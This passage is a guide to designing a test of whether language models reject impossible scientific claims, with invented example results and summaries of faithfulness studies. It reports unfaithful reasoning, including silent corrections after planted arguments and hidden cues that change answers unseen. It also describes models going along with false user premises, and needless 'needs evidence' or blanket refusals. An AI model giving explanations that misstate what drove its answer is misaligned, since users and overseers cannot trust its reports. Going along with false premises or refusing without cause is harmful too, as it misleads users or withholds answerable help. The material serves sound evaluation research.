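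For the two strongest grades, the edit changes the conditions but not the theorem or law, which still determines the right verdict.

Some combinations of science and strength will not exist. Computer science, for example, has no evolved absences. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with their everyday scenarios, where only 15 of the 20 combinations of cue and constraint sounded natural. It is better to leave a combination empty than to fill it with an artificial claim.

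The tester should report scores separately for each strength of constraint, because the total depends on how many of each the tester chose to include. Suppose a model gets both claims right in 23 of the 25 mathematical pairs, 19 of the 25 physical ones, 12 of the 25 about evolved absences and 8 of the 25 about technical limits, for a total of 62 out of 100. If the test instead had 10, 20, 30 and 40 pairs of these four kinds, in that order, the same model would score about 52%.

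The grades also test different abilities. A model can work out the sorting limit from the question, but it has to already know that *Mycoplasma* lacks a cell wall. Technical limits go out of date, so an answer to one of those questions may be marked wrong only because the answer key is old. With only 25 constraints per grade, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so small differences between grades mean little.

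### Invented results for 100 constraints

Suppose one model produces these results:

- It passes the knowledge check for 80 constraints.
- It is selective on 56 of those 80, meaning that it rejects the impossible claim and accepts the matched possible one.
- It is also selective on 6 of the 20 constraints that it does not know.
- On 31 of the 62 selective pairs, its verdict changes correctly after the edit. It accepts the claim after the repair and still rejects it after the unrelated change.

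The model's score of 56 out of 80, or 70% (95% interval about 59% to 79%), measures how well it applies what it knows. On the other 24 known constraints, it could explain what makes the claim impossible but still misjudged at least one claim in the pair. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar figure, the "potemkin rate", the percentage of questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The invented model's equivalent rate is 30%.

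The 6 out of 20 is close to chance, since a model that guessed on every claim would be selective on one pair in four on average, or 5 out of 20. The knowledge check may also have missed something the model knew, which the tester can investigate by rewording the question.

Any score calculated only over the constraints a model knows depends on how demanding the knowledge check is. The potemkin study used one definition question per concept, and it acknowledges that a correct definition may not be enough to establish understanding. Suppose a model passes the check on 80 constraints and is selective on 56 of them. If adding a second question reduces the known constraints to 65, and the model is selective on 52 of those, its score for applying knowledge rises from 70% to 80% even though its verdicts are the same. The tester should therefore settle the check in advance.

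The check must also cover every fact that the claim requires. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) built Korean exam questions that need the same knowledge but differ in how hard it is to apply. They listed the facts behind an existing question, then had GPT-5.5 write harder questions from that list. With the list, 1.9% of the new questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% without it.

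Kim and colleagues had 30 sets in which the same facts supported an easy, a medium and a hard question. Among three Korean models' wrong answers, the share caused by misapplied knowledge rose from 37.3% on the easy questions to 76.9% on the hard ones. These percentages cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often the models misapply knowledge overall. A language model classified the errors. The researchers also kept a new question only if a weak model got it wrong.

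Supplying the facts in the prompt gives more direct evidence of whether poor recall causes the errors. With the facts supplied, seven of the eight models scored between 83.3% and 100% on questions where one rule applied and the model had to judge whether the case met its conditions. The models still made more errors where two rules competed. Without the facts, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both medium and hard questions in the matched sets, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3% on medium questions to 81.7% on hard ones. A tester can likewise rerun the 24 failed pairs with the facts in the prompt. If the model still fails, poor recall is an unlikely explanation.

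The result of 31 out of 62 is well above chance. To pass a pair, a model must accept the repaired claim and also give the right verdict on the unrelated change. Random guessing would do both a quarter of the time, or on about 15 or 16 pairs. If the repair were the only edit, guessing would succeed half the time, and 31 would be a poor result.

Suppose that in 24 of the remaining 31 pairs, the model still rejects the claim after the repair. That would suggest it repeats a stored verdict or rule. In the other seven, it accepts the claim after either edit, so any mention of an engineered organism may be enough to change its answer.

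The fifth item shows whether the model checks a claim when nobody asks it to. If it corrects the premise in 35 of the 62 requests, a user with the same false belief would get no warning in the other 27, even though the model rejected all 62 claims when asked directly. The tester should also report how often the model objects to true premises.

### Patterns of results

The combination of answers to the five items suggests how a model handles a particular constraint.

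| Pattern | Knowledge check | Impossible claim | Possible claim | Claim after repair | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the constraint | Wrong | Guesses | Guesses | Guesses | Usually goes along |
| Knows it but does not apply it | Right | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Goes along |
| Rejects everything | Right or wrong | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Objects, even to a true premise |
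| Recalls the verdict | Often right | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Corrects it or goes along |
| Follows the mechanism | Right | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Corrects it or goes along |

One model can show all five patterns on different constraints, so the useful result is how many constraints fit each row. If the model's answers to a pair of claims match no row, such as when it rejects the possible claim and accepts the impossible one, that pair belongs in a separate group. Assigning it to the nearest row would exaggerate how well the patterns describe the model.

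### Grading the stated reason

After each rejection, the tester asks why the claim is impossible and grades the answer on two questions. Does it name a step that is really broken? If that step fails as described, does the claim become impossible? Here are some possible reasons for rejecting anthocyanins as the source of beetroot's red:

| Stated reason | Names a broken step? | Would it rule out the claim? |
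|---|---|---|
| "Beets make betalains" | No | No, since engineered plants can make both |
| "Beets have no gene for DFR" | No, they have one | Yes, if it were true and nothing replaced the enzyme |
| "Beets lack arGST, which carries the finished pigment into storage" | Yes | Not clearly, since the cell would still make the pigment |
| "Beets lack arGST or any substitute, so they cannot make the coloured anthocyanidin" | Yes | Yes |

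The third answer repeats the view of arGST that most researchers held before 2023. It deserves credit for naming the enzyme but not for its argument, and a single mark for "mentions arGST" would not separate the two.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) scores models by the reasons they give, in a simpler setting. Models checked whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. A model got credit only if it named the outdated document and chose "replaced" from a fixed list of reasons, so objecting to the same document for a content error did not count. A program can score such choices, but in a test of scientific claims, a list of possible broken steps would give the model hints about the mechanism. A tester could first ask the model to explain the problem in its own words, then show it the list.

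Graders should also accept valid reasons that are missing from the answer key. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) compared models' reasons for rejecting 84 false health claims with those of expert reviewers, splitting each explanation into separate arguments. Only 19.0% of GPT-5's 158 arguments matched an expert's. When the researchers also accepted arguments that were faithful to the cited study, relevant and sufficient, the figure rose to 81.6%. That figure may be too high because GPT-5 was one of the three judges of relevance and sufficiency, but requiring a match with an expert's argument would still have been too strict.

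### Whether the reason produced the verdict

One way to test whether a stated reason produced the verdict is to interfere with the written reasoning and see what happens to the answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, did this with 12 open models and 7,186 problems:

1. The model solves a problem normally, writing out its reasoning.
2. It gets the problem again, but its reasoning now begins with a planted argument that contains a subtle mistake and supports a different answer.
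3. The model continues from there and answers.
4. Another language model identifies which answer each part of the two responses supports.

Call the normal response *o* and the response after the planted argument *o*′. Han and colleagues count the reasoning as faithful if

$$\chi(o) = 1,\quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \kappa(o,o') = 1$$

Here *χ* is 1 if the response identifies what was wrong with its earlier reasoning whenever it switches to a different answer. *κ* is 1 if the planted argument changes the model's position, either in its own reasoning or in its final answer.

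For beetroot, the planted text could be an argument that the plant has most of the anthocyanin genes and therefore makes the pigment. A model might accept the claim, or it might reply that one essential enzyme is missing. If its written reasoning follows the planted argument but its answer is still "impossible", the reasoning did not lead to the answer. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction.

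By the researchers' definition, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. The share of faithful results ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and averaged 28.1% in mathematics and 70.2% in legal questions. Accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness once the researchers controlled for differences between models and tasks (*r* = 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31).

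Most failures appeared only after the planted argument, and unexplained switches were comparatively rare in the normal responses, so the 49.7% does not mean that half of all ordinary explanations are false. The formula also counts some good behaviour as unfaithful. A model that spots the planted mistake, explains it and returns to its original answer has *κ* = 0 because neither its position nor its answer has changed, even though its reasoning accounts for its answer.

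This method requires editing the model's reasoning, which developers of closed models usually don't let users do. When Han and colleagues put the planted argument in an earlier message instead, models often treated it as something the user had said.

Another method, counterfactual simulation, works with any model. A reader sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to an altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If the explanation describes what the answer depends on, the predictions should improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of what was possible:

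$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises the reader's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as readers and found gains between 11% and 37% for the 18 models they studied, so the explanations were informative.

But about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when it could have swerved into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

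Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found a much smaller benefit for gpt-oss-120b. Seeing the model's reasoning improved a reader's predictions by about 1.5 percentage points on two sets of questions. They chose altered questions on which the reader and the model disagreed about the right answer, which made the model's behaviour hard to predict.

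The researchers also added cues to some prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. On questions about logical entailment, a reader of the model's reasoning detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed the model's answer. After they trained the model to write more revealing explanations, the reader detected 87%.

The edits in the proposed test already serve as altered questions. If the model says it rejected a claim because an enzyme is missing, restoring the enzyme should change its verdict, provided nothing else is broken. Suppose the model gives a reason that earns full marks for 45 of its 62 selective pairs, but its verdict responds correctly to the edits in only 27 of those 45. In the other 18, unless the model misread the edit, the explanation is correct biology, physics or mathematics but a poor guide to what the model does.

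### Claims the model may have read before

A web search cannot establish that a claim is new to a model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimated how much of MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, models had already seen. The estimate was 13.8% from searching the web and 72.5% from testing the models for signs of memorization. The study found that rewording a question helps if a model has memorized its exact text. If the model has learned the content from many sources, the test needs new material.

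Testers can use rare species and compounds to write claims that nobody is likely to have published. For example, a claim could be about an obscure plant from a betalain family. A model that knows the family's chemistry can still reach the verdict. The prompt should state the family so that the model doesn't fail just because it doesn't recognize the plant's name. Keeping some of the items unpublished protects them from the next round of training.

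A tester can also look directly for signs of memorization. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) measured how often models could guess a missing answer option, assuming that they can reconstruct details of questions they have memorized. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did so much less often on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new options, probably because the other options formed a pattern. A correct guess is therefore weak evidence of memorization without a comparison set of new questions in the same format.

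Published errors need a different control, because rewording a claim does not remove an error that a model has learned from several papers. Such errors can pass peer review for years, as Pucker and Khan document for betalain plants. The tester should mark the affected constraints before running the test and report them separately. A model that fails mainly on these constraints has probably learned the published errors.

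The tester can then add an erroneous source to the prompt and check whether the verdict changes. Shah and colleagues did something similar by removing entries from a record of which standards had been replaced. Given only the two documents, GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the record wrongly listed the old documents as still in force, GPT-5.5 caught 9, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 23 to 1. When the record was labelled as an unverified note, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5 again caught most of the citations it had made them miss, but false alarms also increased.

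### Checking the answer key with experts

Errors in the answer key can easily change a model's score by more than the differences between models. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine answers marked wrong on six benchmarks. In the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, 148 of 152 apparent mistakes came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or poor grading. GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review.

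The way they chose questions to review probably makes that rise too large. For Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt of an earlier run. The corrected set kept 116 of the original 202. If the model scored zero on the 86 removed questions, the removals alone would raise its score from 47% to about 82%. Flawed questions should be removed, but a model can also get credit for matching a wrong answer key, and reviewing only failed questions misses those cases. Specialists should therefore review questions without knowing which ones the model got right.

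When experts cannot agree, the tester should say so instead of taking a vote. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 668 unchanged and repaired 1,143. They published the other 689 as uncertain, each with the reason for the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. The claim that purslane makes anthocyanins with a substitute for arGST could go into a similar group, and not count toward the score, until someone tests the plant.

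### Repeated runs and rules fixed in advance

A model can give different verdicts on the same prompt, so each prompt needs several runs. With seven runs, a rejection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 37 percentage points, and with 30 runs the margin is still about 18. Seven runs may be enough to estimate an average over 100 constraints, but not to draw a conclusion about a single constraint.

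Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used 30 runs to study individual mistakes. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short program's random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the program's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15. A tester could use the same thresholds for individual constraints and treat changes between 15 and 50 points as inconclusive.

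Consistent answers can still be wrong. In the study by Ghafoor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 with a detailed prompt gave every claim the same verdict in all three runs, but it rejected fewer than half of the false claims.

The tester should decide how to analyse the results before seeing any, including what counts as passing the knowledge check, how many runs must agree and which items to exclude. Li and colleagues published digital fingerprints of their scenarios before querying any model, so that others could detect later changes. They changed one rule, lowering the required average naturalness rating from 4 out of 5 to 3 because the original threshold would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria. They based this change on the ratings alone and recorded it. A recorded change like this is much less worrying than one made after seeing which model benefits.

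### Scoring "needs evidence"

Models often decline to give a verdict. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compared three language models with a smaller classifier that judges whether a text supports or contradicts a claim. In 75% to 89% of the cases where a language model and the classifier disagreed, the language model answered "Not Enough Evidence" and the classifier gave a definite verdict. The language model was right in 76% to 78% of the disagreements, so many of these answers were justified. But some claims came from SciFact, where every claim in the test had a definite label, so "Not Enough Evidence" was always wrong.

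A cautious model can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the scoring rule. If the tester accepts "needs evidence" as correct for both impossible and possible claims, a model that always gives that answer gets full marks. The tester should record it as a third verdict and mark in advance the prompts for which it is right. If a prompt describes an unnamed plant and doesn't say which enzymes it has, "needs evidence" is the best answer. It is wrong for the sorting claim, because no evidence is missing. When the prompt contains enough information, "needs evidence" counts as neither a rejection nor an acceptance, so a pair with that answer can't count as selective.

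### What the test cannot show

Even a perfect result would leave the model's internal process unknown, and reading the model's activations cannot yet replace running the edits. Karvonen and colleagues asked one model to predict whether an edit would change a target model's behaviour, and gave it three tools for interpreting the target's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

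The scores also cannot be used to predict how often a model will mislead a laboratory's staff. That depends on how many of the staff's questions contain an impossible premise, how much they already know and whether they check the answers. A laboratory would have to sample its own questions to find out.

Finally, specialists have already worked out every constraint in the test. A model could apply all of them and still miss one that nobody has noticed in a new system. To test for this more closely, a tester could wait until researchers publish a new constraint, then give a model trained before the publication only the facts known earlier and ask whether a claim that violates the constraint is possible.
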